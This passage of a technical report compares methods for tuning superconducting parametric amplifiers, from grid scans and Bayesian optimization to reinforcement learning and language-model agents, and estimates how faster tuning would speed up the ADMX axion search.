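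Wood and colleagues therefore scan in stages. A coarse scan, which takes from an hour or two to a whole night, finds the promising regions. Fine scans of two controls, with the third held fixed, then show how small the steps need to be. Finally, a fine scan of all three controls within a small region takes roughly two days. The search can still miss the best operating point if the coarse scan lands between the teeth near that point.

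The scan's main advantage is that it maps how the gain changes around each operating point. Two settings both gave 15 to 20 dB over about 3 GHz, but they differed in sensitivity to bias. Adding 5 µA changed the gain curve considerably at the setting close to breakdown, and much less at the other, which used less pump power and more bias. Lilja, Mukhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Performance optimization of cascaded traveling wave Josephson parametric amplifiers*, likewise recommend a bias at which small changes have little effect. They tuned two amplifiers in series by setting the second for flat gain and low noise and then adjusting the first.

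A map also helps when one amplifier serves several qubits. *Optimizing Pump Conditions of Parametric Amplifiers for Fast Multiplexed Readout* (2026) describes a sweep of pump frequency and power that records the gain and the SNRI at each qubit's readout frequency. The better pump setting differed between two qubits, so the experimenter has to choose a compromise.

A grid scan detailed enough to train a reinforcement learning agent also contains the best setting anyone has measured. The experimenter can use that setting until the amplifier changes, which is when the agent becomes useful.

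### A look-up table for the JPA

A haloscope needs a new JPA setting at every frequency step, so CAPP measures the settings in advance. Kutlu and colleagues build the table as follows:

1. With the pump off, they measure the JPA's resonant frequency at different coil currents.
2. At both ends of the desired frequency range, they vary the pump frequency and power to find the region where the JPA has gain.
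3. They map the gain over that region at many coil currents. A typical data set contains 341 such maps.
4. They fill in the gaps between measured points by linear interpolation.
5. They sort the points into frequency intervals of 10 kHz and into ranges of gain, and keep the point with the lowest pump power in each group, because it also has the lowest noise.

For example, the table lists a coil current of −259.654 µA, a pump frequency of 11.7245 GHz and a pump power of −5.2 dBm for a signal near 5.86225 GHz and a gain of 20 to 22 dB. During the search, the software looks up the entry for the cavity's frequency and adjusts the pump power until the gain is within 0.4 dB of 20 dB. This correction takes most of the 2 seconds.

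The table takes about 12 hours to measure for 120 MHz and then remains valid for the whole cooldown, typically more than a month. CAPP used the method to search from 5.83 to 5.94 GHz in 5,500 steps of 20 kHz. The 12 hours add about 8 seconds to each step, which brings the total to nearly 10 seconds per step. HAYSTAC's live routine takes about 6 seconds per step. The table saves refrigerator time only if the experimenters cover the same range more than once, but it moves most of the work out of the data-taking loop.

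Tables that CAPP built in separate cooldowns gave nearly identical noise. This result and Boutan's remark that quantum-limited amplifiers often behave differently every cooldown can both be true, because the settings that gave the lowest noise may have changed between cooldowns. Kutlu and colleagues compared the noise that each table achieved but do not report whether the settings were the same.

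The type of device may also matter. Stray magnetic flux shifts a JPA's resonance, but changing the coil current can largely cancel the shift. In a KI-TWPA, trapped vortices absorb part of the signal, and no control can undo that. Conditions also differ. CAPP held the coldest plate at 40 mK and shields its JPAs magnetically, while PNNL tested its amplifiers unshielded in a strong magnet. Conditions may well matter more than device type, because Boutan's remark also covers JPAs, and the gain of the Princeton KI-TWPA changed little between cooldowns.

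A table for a KI-TWPA would be harder to build than CAPP's, which can be interpolated because a JPA's best settings change smoothly. In the part of the table that Kutlu and colleagues print, the pump power for 20 to 22 dB is the same across six neighbouring frequency intervals. On the Oxford amplifier, interpolating between points 20 MHz apart would miss the comb. The table would also need separate entries for each magnetic field, and the hysteresis that Janssen and colleagues found could make even those unreliable.

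In a stable field, however, a table of settings could make a KI-TWPA more useful to a haloscope. Wood and colleagues found the setting with the highest gain at each signal frequency. Each setting works best in a narrow band, but switching between them as the cavity is tuned would give high gain over a wide range.

### Nelder–Mead search

The Nelder–Mead method looks for a good setting by comparing a few measurements and moving away from the worst. With two controls it compares three settings, which form a triangle on a map of the controls, and with three controls it compares four.

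Suppose the aim is low noise, and the starting triangle has these invented values, with each control given as a change from a first guess:

| Setting | Bias current | Pump power | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 µA | 0 dB | 0.40 K |
| B | +1 µA | −0.4 dB | 0.44 K |
| C | −1 µA | −0.4 dB | 0.52 K |

1. **Reflection.** C is the worst, so the program tries the point directly opposite it, on the other side of the midpoint between A and B. This is +2 µA and 0 dB. If the noise there is between that of A and B, the new point replaces C.
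2. **Expansion.** If the new point is even better than A, the program goes twice as far from the midpoint, to +3.5 µA and +0.2 dB, and keeps the better of the two new points.
3. **Contraction.** If the reflected point is worse than B, the program tries a point closer to the midpoint.
4. **Shrinkage.** If that fails too, the program moves B and C halfway towards A and starts again with the smaller triangle.

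In *Parameter optimization of Josephson parametric amplifiers using a heuristic search algorithm*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) used this method on a JPA at CAPP. They argue that stored settings can become unreliable because temperature, interference and the magnetic background change during an experiment. They varied the coil current and pump power to minimize the noise temperature of the whole receiver. They based the starting triangle on earlier measurements of how both controls should change with frequency.

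They calculated the noise from the gain and output noise with the JPA on and off, much as in the SNRI method. The results agreed with hot-and-cold measurements to within 2%. Before each noise measurement, the program checked for saturation by halving the power of the test tone. If the gain rose by more than 10%, the program lowered the pump power by 0.01 dB and checked again.

Ten iterations took 2 to 3 minutes. At a gain of around 20 dB, the system noise was about 1.5 photons, half a photon above the quantum limit for a whole receiver. The search also found workable settings at frequencies where the JPA behaved abnormally, probably because of an impedance mismatch.

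Nelder–Mead is about a hundred times slower per step than the table, but Kim and colleagues took steps of 200 kHz, ten times larger than those of Kutlu and colleagues. Per megahertz, Nelder–Mead takes 10 to 15 minutes. The table takes about 8, including the time to build it but not the noise measurements. The studies used different frequency ranges and did not run the methods side by side, so they don't show which finds lower noise. CAPP has used both, according to *Josephson Parametric Amplifier based Quantum Noise Limited Amplifier Development for Axion Search*.

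Nelder–Mead is a local method, so it settles on a good setting near its start even if a better one exists elsewhere. This matters little for a JPA with a good first guess. On a KI-TWPA, the search may climb the nearest tooth of the comb and stop there. For this reason, Wood and colleagues rule out searches that only follow the slope of the gain.

Running the search from several starting points reduces the problem. Janssen and colleagues did this with a KI-TWPA, maximizing the average SNRI between 4 and 8 GHz and finding new pump settings at each temperature and magnetic field. A simple search has already done much of what PNNL wants from its agent. Janssen's amplifier had only two controls, though, and a third would require more starting points.

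### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization uses all previous measurements to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at every setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The model assumes that nearby settings give similar results.

For example, suppose the program expects an SNRI of m = 5 dB before it measures anything, with a standard deviation of σ = 3 dB. It then measures y = 9 dB with the pump at 14.20 GHz. If the measurement has no error, the prediction for a pump frequency at a distance d is

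m + ρ(y − m), with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²),

where ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²) is the correlation between the two settings. The length scale ℓ describes how quickly the results change with the control, and here it is 20 MHz.

The program now has to decide where to measure next. One rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction and picks the setting with the highest total:

| Pump frequency | Predicted SNRI | Standard deviation | Total with 2 deviations | Total with 3 deviations |
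|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.21 GHz | 8.53 dB | 1.41 dB | **11.35** | 12.76 |
| 14.26 GHz | 5.04 dB | 3.00 dB | 11.04 | **14.04** |

The program stays near the good result with the smaller multiple and explores with the larger one. After each measurement, it updates the model and chooses again.

Bayesian optimization works best when measurements are slow, because it needs few of them and its calculations take little time by comparison. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that computing time at the SuperKEKB collider in Japan was negligible compared with measurement time. A gain sweep on an amplifier, however, takes only a second or so. The time needed to fit a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements make each fit about a thousand times slower.

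The comb is a bigger problem for a KI-TWPA. To follow a ripple with a period of 8 MHz, the model might need a length scale of about 2 MHz in pump frequency. A measurement at 14.20 GHz would then be practically no help in predicting the result at 14.21 GHz, and the program would need many more measurements. A model that ignores the ripple could still find the right region, and a fine scan could then find the best point within it.

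The usual selection rules also allow large jumps, which could push the combined bias and pump current past breakdown. Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) prevent such jumps on an accelerator at Los Alamos by limiting how far each control can move in one step (*Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*).

Bayesian optimization has helped design a traveling-wave parametric amplifier (TWPA), though that is a different task from tuning one. *JCO* (2025) used it on a simulated Josephson TWPA. After 22 hours of simulations, the optimization took about 2 hours, and a further simulation found an operating point with about 20 dB of gain.

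### Comparisons on particle accelerators

The most detailed comparison with reinforcement learning was done on an electron accelerator in Hamburg, not an amplifier. In *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning*, Kaiser, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested five methods of setting five magnets to give the beam a requested position and size on a screen. A trial succeeded if the average error fell below 40 µm.

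| Method | Median final error, simulation | Success rate, simulation | Median final error, real machine | Success rate, real machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 460 µm | 0% | – | – |
| Nelder–Mead | 270 µm | 1% | – | – |
| Extremum seeking | 81 µm | 17% | – | – |
| Bayesian optimization | 45 µm | 43% | 44 µm | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 µm | 92% | 24 µm | 55% |

The researchers ran 300 trials in simulation but only 22 on the real machine, where the agent's advantage was much smaller. The agent succeeded in 12 of those 22 (55%) and Bayesian optimization in 10 (45%). The agent had the smaller final error in 13, but two equally good methods would produce a result at least that lopsided in the agent's favour about a quarter of the time. The screen's accuracy of about 20 µm also limited how much better the agent's final result could be. The agent's speed is more convincing,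 because in successful trials it reached the target in a median of 12 steps, compared with 45 for Bayesian optimization.

The agent had a large head start because it had trained for 6 million steps in a fast simulation, while Bayesian optimization started each trial with five random measurements and no earlier data. When Kaiser and colleagues gave Bayesian optimization 100 measurements from a related task, it converged faster, and it improved more when the two tasks were more alike. It could converge in a single step if the conditions were identical.

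PNNL's agent can't easily get such a head start. At one second per step, 6 million live measurements would take 69 days, and simple models of a KI-TWPA often fail to match the real device. Several of the Hamburg group's earlier agents worked well in simulation but failed on the accelerator. Training on recorded data doesn't require a simulator, but Bayesian optimization could also start from the same data.

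In the comparison, the agent also moved the magnets more smoothly, which reduced hysteresis. When the beam missed the screen, the agent usually recovered within a few steps, while Bayesian optimization wandered because its measurements no longer provided a direction to follow. A KI-TWPA presents the same difficulty, because large areas of the map have no gain where the film stops superconducting or the pump is too weak.

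Leon and colleagues provide a newer comparison, although it doesn't include reinforcement learning. In simulations with a measurement error of 2%, Nelder–Mead appeared to find the best settings, partly because the search favored settings that the error made look better than they were. When the researchers evaluated the final settings without the error, Nelder–Mead did worse than both versions of Bayesian optimization with restricted steps, but better than standard Bayesian optimization. An amplifier that occasionally switches states could distort the search in the same way.

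Leon and colleagues also tested what happens when the accelerator drifts. One method, extremum seeking, varies every control slightly, each at its own frequency, and uses the response to move towards better settings. HAYSTAC's feedback circuit does something similar with the JPA's flux. In a simulation where the accelerator drifted back and forth, extremum seeking got an average of 82.7% of the particles to the end in the later part of the run, compared with 81.1% for the better version of Bayesian optimization and 76.7% for fixed settings. But extremum seeking did badly at first, so they combined the two methods, using Bayesian optimization to find a good region and then extremum seeking to follow the drift. On the real accelerator, the combination cut beam losses by about 25%, though they did only one run for each set of starting data.

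However, old data can be misleading. Leon and colleagues could calibrate their simulation with one week or one month of machine records, but not with three months. Any method that relies on recordings from a previous cooldown might have similar trouble.

A physical model can also shorten the search. In *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026), Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues tuned an accelerator at TRIUMF in Vancouver by using a model to set the focusing and Bayesian optimization to set only the steering. This took a sixth to a quarter as many iterations as optimizing everything at once. For a KI-TWPA, an operator could measure where the band gap lies at each bias current and search only the pump frequencies near it. The model needs measured values because a film with a resistivity just 5% above the design value can have a completely different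 gain curve, according to calculations by Wood and colleagues.

The newest approach is meant to save experts' time. *Large language models for human-machine collaborative particle accelerator tuning through natural language* (Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler, 2025) showed that a language model can tune part of an accelerator from a written description of the task, without a specialist first adapting an algorithm.

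### When is each method the best choice?

| Method | Works best when |
|---|---|
| Grid scan | The device is new, conditions are stable, and the experimenter wants a map |
| Look-up table | The same settings recur many times within one cooldown |
| Nelder–Mead | A good first guess exists and the measurements are fairly free of noise |
| Bayesian optimization | Measurements are slow and the results change smoothly with the controls |
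| Extremum seeking | The amplifier is already near a good setting and drifts slowly |
| Reinforcement learning | The amplifier needs frequent retuning under varied conditions that the training covered |

How often the amplifier needs retuning may decide whether an agent is worth training. Suppose training takes 4 hours, and the agent then tunes in 30 seconds while Nelder–Mead takes 3 minutes. The time saved would equal the training time after 96 tunings. A haloscope with a JPA would reach that number quickly, since Kim and colleagues covered about 530 frequencies. A KI-TWPA, which needs retuning far less often, might take years. The estimate changes if one agent can serve many amplifiers, or if the field changes constantly.

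### A fair test for PNNL's agent

A fair test would compare the agent with simpler methods on the same amplifier in the same cooldown. The obvious candidates are a coarse-to-fine grid search, Nelder–Mead with several starting points, and Bayesian optimization. Each method should have the same safety limits and access to the same recordings. The methods should alternate in random order so that drift and trapped flux don't favour one of them.

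Each method should also get the same time limit, set in minutes instead of steps so that it includes waiting for the refrigerator to cool. Ten minutes would allow up to 400 gain sweeps at 1.5 seconds each, or fewer if the method also measures noise. The researchers should report the time spent on training and preliminary scans separately, because it will matter differently to a laboratory that tunes its amplifier twice a year than to one that tunes it every few minutes.

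The target should be a noise level across a stated band, such as 1.5 photons from 5 to 7 GHz, and a hot-and-cold measurement should confirm a sample of the results. The researchers could then compare how often each method reaches the target, how long it takes, and how often it drives the film out of its superconducting state. Testing one method from a hundred starting points would take 17 hours, so testing the agent and the three alternatives would take about three days, plus time for the noise checks.

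The test should also include random search, because it shows how hard the task is. If one setting in ten meets the target, 30 random tries will find at least one 96% of the time, so the agent's success would mean little.

The researchers should then repeat the comparison in a new magnetic field. If the agent does better only under the conditions in its recordings, a stored table could match it.

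## How does it compare with other AI control of quantum hardware?

PNNL's agent is a small trained controller that chooses new values for three settings after each measurement. Google has used a related method to keep a quantum processor's controls from drifting out of tune. Several projects from 2026 instead use a language model, either to plan and interpret the measurements or to write a program that does the tuning. None of them reports tuning a parametric amplifier. A conventional tuner written by a language model looks like the strongest alternative to PNNL's agent for that task, because it would run about as fast and be much easier to inspect.

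### Learning from a quantum computer's errors

Quantum error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones. About once a microsecond, the processor measures some of the qubits to check the rest for errors without disturbing the stored information. A decoder program uses the failed checks, called error detection events, to work out a correction. These events become more frequent if the controls drift.

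In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, Google's researchers train an agent to minimize the average rate of error detection events on Willow, a superconducting processor. Their ultimate aim is to reduce the logical error rate, which is how often the stored information is wrong even after correction. They train on the detection rate because it is always available. Logical errors are so rare on a good processor that measuring their rate takes too long, and during a real computation nobody knows the correct answer to compare with. In a simple model of the error-correcting code they tested most, a 1% drop in the detection rate lowers the logical error rate by about 3%, and measurements on the processor roughly agreed.

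The agent's controls include the amplitude, frequency and shape of the microwave pulses that act on single qubits, and the coupling strength and qubit frequencies for operations on pairs. In the main drift test it adjusted 924 parameters at once. It has no neural network. For each parameter it keeps a bell curve, whose centre is the current best guess and whose width determines how far the agent explores. Learning proceeds in rounds:

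1. The agent draws 40 complete sets of parameters from the curves.
2. The processor runs about 100,000 error correction cycles with each set.
3. The agent compares the detection rates and moves the curves towards the better sets.

Each check depends only on nearby operations, so the algorithm uses its result to adjust only the parameters that can affect that check. In simulations with up to almost 40,000 parameters, this kept the learning speed independent of the processor's size.

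The researchers then made several controls drift on purpose. When the agent adjusted them, the logical error rate was 24% lower on average than with fixed settings, and its standard deviation was 2.4 times smaller. The headline 3.5-fold gain in stability also includes retuning the decoder. That step relied on the logical error rate itself, so it would be harder during a real computation. On a processor that experts had already calibrated, the agent cut the logical error rate by a further 20%.

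Google's agent was slow, however. It needed about 130 rounds to respond to a sudden change, at 1 to 10 minutes per round, or 2 to 22 hours in total. Most of that time is overhead. The error correction cycles take about 4 seconds per round, so a system without the overhead could respond in under 9 minutes. The experiments also repeated a short program many times. Google has shown the controls being adjusted during a single long computation only in simulation, where it helped as long as the drift was slow.

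The same signal, the detection rate, could help tune an amplifier in an error-corrected quantum computer. A noisy amplifier makes the electronics misread more checks, which raises the detection rate, so the agent could adjust the amplifier's three settings along with its other parameters. A haloscope produces no such signal and needs separate gain and noise readings. Google's method also explores in small steps around its current settings. This works well for correcting slow drift, but on a KI-TWPA the agent could get stuck on a minor peak of the gain comb.

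In 2024, Chatterjee and colleagues tested their agent's readout pulses on IBM processors. On one processor, the agent's pulse read the qubit and reset the resonator in 470 nanoseconds with an error of 0.46%, compared with 1,400 nanoseconds and 0.70% for the default settings. The pulse's shape was so regular that the researchers could replace it with a formula, which needs no agent and gave an error of 0.57%. If the PNNL agent's choices follow a similarly simple pattern, its developers could replace the network with a rule.

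### A language model that writes the controller

QuEra builds quantum computers from neutral atoms and controls the atoms with lasers that must stay at exact frequencies. A feedback system locks each laser to its frequency, but a strong disturbance can break the lock. The laser may then settle at a neighbouring wavelength, where it looks locked but is useless. An expert needed 5 to 10 minutes to restore the laser and sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night.

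QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports the company's own results from giving this job to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude tried recoveries on a test laser, read the instruments and improved its method. It then wrote an ordinary program that identifies the type of disturbance and runs the matching recovery. Claude plays no part while this program runs. The program reports success only if the lock signal and a separate wavelength measurement both confirm it.

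QuEra tested the program on seven types of fault, with 100 timed trials of each, and it recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials. Recovery took between 0.9 and about 14 seconds. In the other five trials, the program correctly did not report success, and QuEra attributes all five to one condition of the test equipment. The program also recovered the laser all 43 times it jumped to a wrong wavelength on its own during the pilot, which is valuable evidence because these faults were not designed as tests.

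However, QuEra gives no results for its earlier handwritten recovery script on the same faults, so the test doesn't show how much the language model improved on that script. The script had taken a team two to three weeks to write. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* also notes that the pilot covered only one subsystem.

QuEra's next task was closer to amplifier tuning. Claude adjusted 12 interdependent settings of the feedback system to reduce the laser's noise, and this time the model remained involved during the tuning. After about 12,500 evaluations, the noise was five times lower. The lock had been dropping 1.6 times an hour, but with the new settings it held throughout a test of about 19 hours. Measurements from a separate instrument, which the agent could not use during tuning, showed that the result was as good as a specialist's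 manual tuning across most of the band. They also showed that the agent had suppressed a resonance near 220 kHz that the specialist had missed. Claude then tuned the laser at a second wavelength in one night.

Running 12,500 evaluations on an amplifier would be practical if each were a gain sweep, because at 1.5 seconds per sweep they would take just over five hours.

### Language models that run the measurements

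At MIT, a language model took over much of a researcher's routine work. In *Case Study*, Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to the laboratory's control software and gave it a previously unmeasured six-qubit chip. The MIT researchers ran the experiments, with advice from OpenAI staff. The agent chose the settings for each measurement, examined the plots, and either tried again or saved the result for the next step. The researchers intervened to improve only 4 of the 40 target measurements on the four fixed-frequency qubits.

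The agent had more trouble with faint signals. On a qubit with an adjustable frequency, it accepted a scan that probably missed the signal in places, and a researcher had to ask for a better one. The agent later supervised a loop that took 200 measurements overnight. Yankelevich and colleagues say that agents generally take longer than experienced researchers and sometimes overlook an obvious physical cause of failure. Agents still save people time because they can work unattended. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (2026) likewise says that experts may still find the best settings faster.

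*Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. A language-model agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits on a processor in 4.7 hours, and the researchers estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24. In a direct comparison on 16 qubits, the agent took 0.6 hours and the expert took 3.8. The agent followed written procedures with numerical pass marks and went back to an earlier step when a result failed.

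In their results, the qubits kept their phase for a median of 7.9 microseconds with the agent's settings and 14.4 with the expert's. The agent had not fine-tuned the magnetic flux, so the qubits were running some way from their best operating points. Its pass marks checked whether each measurement was sound, not whether a better setting existed. An amplifier agent whose only pass mark was a minimum gain could stop too early in the same way.

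### Recognizing drift

An agent also has to notice when the equipment has changed during a measurement. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) used several language-model agents to study defects in diamond, whose spins respond to microwave pulses and can be read with light. One agent acted as principal investigator and another ran the experiment. The agents aimed to show that ten calibration measurements were enough to predict how the spins would respond to other pulse sequences.

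The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria the principal investigator had set in advance, but it failed two control tests. One of these checked that shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount made no difference. The experimenting agent traced the failures to drift. The signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and jumped by another 2.9% when someone switched on the room lights. The experiment alternated between two programs every ten minutes, so the drift looked like a difference between them.

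The principal investigator classified the run as inconclusive because the agent had set a rule beforehand that any failed control made a run inconclusive. The agents then changed the procedure without relaxing the criteria. Alternating every 30 seconds wasn't enough, but switching the phase within a single program worked, and a new six-hour run passed every test. Finding the cause and redesigning the measurement took more judgement than applying the rule.

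Recognizing drift doesn't always solve the problem. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes an agent that ran 151 diamond experiments unattended in 20.8 hours. Drift limited the precision of 25 of the 34 scored experiments. The agent spent most of the last five hours testing a possible cause but didn't get a clear answer.

A missing signal can be just as ambiguous. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), an agent found no resonance where it expected one, concluded that the microscope had probably lost track of its target, and scanned the area again. On a KI-TWPA, missing gain could be caused by a bad pump frequency, trapped flux or a film that has stopped superconducting, and each needs a different response.

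An amplifier tuner could detect drift by regularly remeasuring one reference setting. If the gain or noise there has changed, the tuner can't fairly compare settings measured before the change with those measured after it. This check would help PNNL's agent as much as a language model, because drift distorts the agent's rewards too.

### Speed, data and transfer

The table separates a language model that makes decisions during tuning from a program that it has written beforehand.

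| | Trained controller | Language model in the loop | Program written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per decision | Much faster than a gain sweep | Often slower than a gain sweep | Much faster than a gain sweep |
| Data needed | Many trials, on recordings or a live device | Written instructions, examples and sometimes many measurements | Hardware tests during development |
| Transfer to a new device | May need retraining | The procedure carries over, but the values need measuring again | Works if the program measures the device's own limits |
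| Ease of checking | Mainly by testing its behavior | People can read its records, but it may decide differently next time | People can read the code and repeat the tests |
| Safeguards | Limits on a few outputs | Limits on every instrument it can reach | The same limits, plus a code review |

The model tries settings more slowly than a small network if it has to choose a new one after every sweep. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to choose each setting and a sweep takes 1.5 seconds. It can then try 28 settings in ten minutes, while a small network could try about 400. The difference shrinks if the model orders a scan of several hundred points with one command, and it becomes negligible if each measurement takes hours, as a careful noise measurement can. Anthropic recommends code files for devices that have to act faster than the model can reason.

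The data requirements are harder to compare. Google's agent used about half a billion error correction cycles to respond to one sudden change, but a processor can produce that many in minutes. The language models already had general knowledge of physics and programming, yet the MIT group still spent several months working out what information its agent needed. The most useful material included descriptions of common failures and example plots of good and bad measurements. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on records of human-supervised calibrations.

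A written procedure should transfer to a new amplifier more easily than a network that has learned particular currents and frequencies. But language models can also repeat procedures from their training when given new ones. Xu and colleagues gave four fine-tuned models new instructions for a chip that was not in their training data. The best model followed them in all six sessions. Another model of the same size sometimes returned to the old procedure, and even to old parameter values, while two smaller models failed. On an amplifier, reusing an old bias current could stop a film with a lower critical current from superconducting. The test did not measure how well the models calibrated the new chip.

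### Checks and safeguards

Researchers can't tell from a neural network's weights why it makes its choices, so they have to test it under many conditions. But it has only three outputs, which limits the harm it can do. A language model with access to the laboratory's software can write new code and operate any connected instrument, so its limits have to be ones it can't change.

QuEra connected Claude to the laser through the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for letting AI agents operate physical devices. The software for each device enforces limits that people have set, whatever commands the model sends. Mansouri and colleagues used a separate safety agent, which human researchers configured with maximum values for voltage, power and other settings.

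A KI-TWPA also needs a current limit that follows its critical current as the magnetic field changes. The model should not be able to raise that limit, even if it predicts a better setting above the limit.

People also need to supervise the model's physical reasoning. Anthropic reports that in another project with the same standard, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors. A loose cable or a warm refrigerator could mislead an amplifier agent in the same way.

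### A language model that writes an amplifier tuner

A language model could write a tuner for PNNL's amplifier much as Claude wrote the laser program. The tuner might work like this:

1. Measure the critical current and set a limit on the combined bias and pump current.
2. Find the band gap at several bias currents.
3. Scan pump frequencies near the gap, first coarsely and then in steps of about 1 MHz.
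4. Measure the SNRI at the most promising settings.
5. If the film stops superconducting, let it recover and resume at a lower power.

These are conventional methods, and a skilled programmer could combine them without AI. The language model's advantage is that it can test the program on the amplifier, examine the failures and revise the code overnight. It could also adapt the program to a new chip. Once the program works, the laboratory can run it without the model.

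The main difficulty is knowing when the tuner has succeeded. QuEra's program can detect a false lock by comparing the laser's wavelength with a known target. But nobody knows in advance the best noise level that a particular KI-TWPA can reach in a particular field, so a tuner that stops on a minor peak of the gain comb may look successful until a thorough scan finds a better setting.

QuEra's testing method would work well for PNNL's amplifiers. PNNL could cause each of several faults a hundred times: stop the film from superconducting, lock one control, warm the amplifier, or change the magnetic field. The trials would show how reliably the tuner recovers and whether it ever falsely reports success. PNNL could also test its agent on the same faults.

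The trained controller would be more likely to succeed where conditions change constantly and fixed rules become too complicated, such as during a magnet ramp that leaves flux trapped in the film. It could learn from experience how the amplifier's recent history affects the next adjustment. For occasional tuning after a cooldown, the written program seems the better first choice, because the laboratory can spare a few hours for scanning and doesn't need a trained policy.

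The two approaches can also work together. A language model could do the planning that Boutan originally wanted from his own agent, check for faults and find a good region, and then let a trained controller make the rapid adjustments.

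## How much would faster tuning help?

Faster tuning could speed up ADMX's search by between a few percent and a factor of about 1.6, depending on how much of the search time is spent tuning the amplifier. Published timings point to the lower end. A quantum computer's KI-TWPA should need retuning so rarely that faster tuning would save little running time, and a quieter operating point would help more. These are projections, because nobody has published an axion search or a qubit readout that used PNNL's agent.

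### Where ADMX's time goes

ADMX searches by repeating a short cycle. Carosi, Cisneros and colleagues (2025), in *Search for Axion Dark Matter from 1.1 to 1.3 GHz with ADMX*, describe it for the run from December 2023 to November 2024:

1. The software sends a swept tone through the cavity to measure its resonant frequency and quality factor.
2. It reflects another swept tone off the antenna to measure how strongly the antenna couples to the cavity.
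3. It switches off the tones and records the power from the cavity for 100 seconds.
4. It moves the tuning rod, which shifts the resonance, and starts again.

Every 5 to 10 cycles, the software also re-optimizes the JPA by sweeping its bias current and pump power.

An axion can show up only in step 3, when the experiment records data. *Search for dark matter axions at 1-2 micro-eV with a RADES-DarkQuantum haloscope* (2026), a plan for a haloscope at CERN, counts all other time as dead time. Boutan wrote in his May 2025 slides that JPA-related measurements take up more than 40% of ADMX's loop and that the amplifier is the experiment's primary source of dead time.

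Suppose those tasks take 40 of every 100 units of time. If a faster tuner shortens them by 90%, they take 4 units, the whole loop takes 64, and the search runs 100/64 = 1.56 times as fast. Removing them entirely would leave 60 units, so the speed-up can't exceed 1.67. In general,

speed-up = 1/(1 − p + p/k),

where p is the share of the loop that the tasks take and k is how many times faster they become. Most of the benefit comes early. Merely halving the time already gives a speed-up of 1.25.

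### What does the 40% include?

Boutan's slides don't define "JPA related measurements" or specify which run the figure describes. The loop they list includes both rebiasing the amplifiers and measuring the noise temperature, and a faster tuner would shorten only the rebiasing.

*Axion Dark Matter eXperiment* reports that ADMX recorded 197,680 spectra of 100 seconds each in its 2018 run, or 229 days of recording. The run lasted from January to October, at most 304 days, so ADMX was recording for at least 75% of the time. All other tasks, including amplifier tuning, together took a quarter of the time or less.

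According to the same paper's time budget, rebiasing took 25% of a cycle but happened only every five to seven cycles. A cycle without rebiasing lasted about two minutes, so each rebiasing took roughly 40 seconds, and rebiasing used about 5% of the total time. The budget also lists recording as 98% of the time, a figure that *Superconducting Resonator Development for the Axion Dark Matter eXperiment* (2024) repeats, but 100 seconds of recording in a two-minute cycle is only 83%. In the previous run, which used an older kind of amplifier, ADMX recorded for about 70% of each 150-second cycle, according to a companion paper also titled *Axion Dark Matter eXperiment*.

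Rebiasing takes longer in the current run. Dyson and colleagues report that it takes 75 seconds and happens every 20 kHz on average. If ADMX still records for 100 seconds per cycle and rebiases every 5 to 10 cycles, rebiasing takes up between 7% and 13% of the time.

Boutan's figure may describe a single cycle that includes a rebiasing. With 100 seconds of recording and 75 of rebiasing, the JPA takes 43% of the time, which fits "more than 40%". This is a guess, and the figure could instead include noise calibrations or failed attempts at tuning. But the single-cycle explanation would reconcile the slides with the published timings and with the statement by Gonski and colleagues that rebiasing dominates ADMX's dead time, since rebiasing can be the largest part of the dead time even if the dead time is small.

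| Share of the loop spent on the JPA | Speed-up if JPA tasks shrink by 90% | Speed-up if they disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (2018 run) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 7% (75 seconds every 10 cycles) | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 13% (75 seconds every 5 cycles) | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 40% (Boutan's slides) | 1.56 | 1.67 |

A 90% cut in tuning time is realistic, but it doesn't require reinforcement learning. ADMX finds its settings with what Dyson and colleagues call a naïve grid search. HAYSTAC's conventional routine takes about 6 seconds, 92% less than ADMX's 75. The two experiments use different JPAs, so ADMX might not reach 6 seconds, but a better search could achieve much of the gain.

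Tuning less often would also save time. The CERN haloscope's software will estimate the system noise from the recorded data and inject a calibration tone only if the noise has drifted.

These time figures are for JPAs, while PNNL's agent tunes KI-TWPAs. A KI-TWPA would not need retuning to follow the cavity, but it would still need retuning if it drifted as much as a JPA. ADMX may be rebiasing largely to correct drift, because it rebiases every 20 kHz in the current run, while the JPA of Carosi and colleagues amplified a band 20 MHz wide, a thousand times that interval.

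### Scan rate and noise

The time saved is only half of the calculation, because the amplifier's settings also determine how long ADMX has to record at each frequency. The power of an axion signal is proportional to B²·V·C·Q, where B is the magnetic field, V the cavity's volume, Q its quality factor with the antenna attached, and C a number that expresses how well the cavity's electric field lines up with the magnet's field. The signal-to-noise ratio after a recording time t is

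SNR = P/(k·T_sys·b) · √(b·t),

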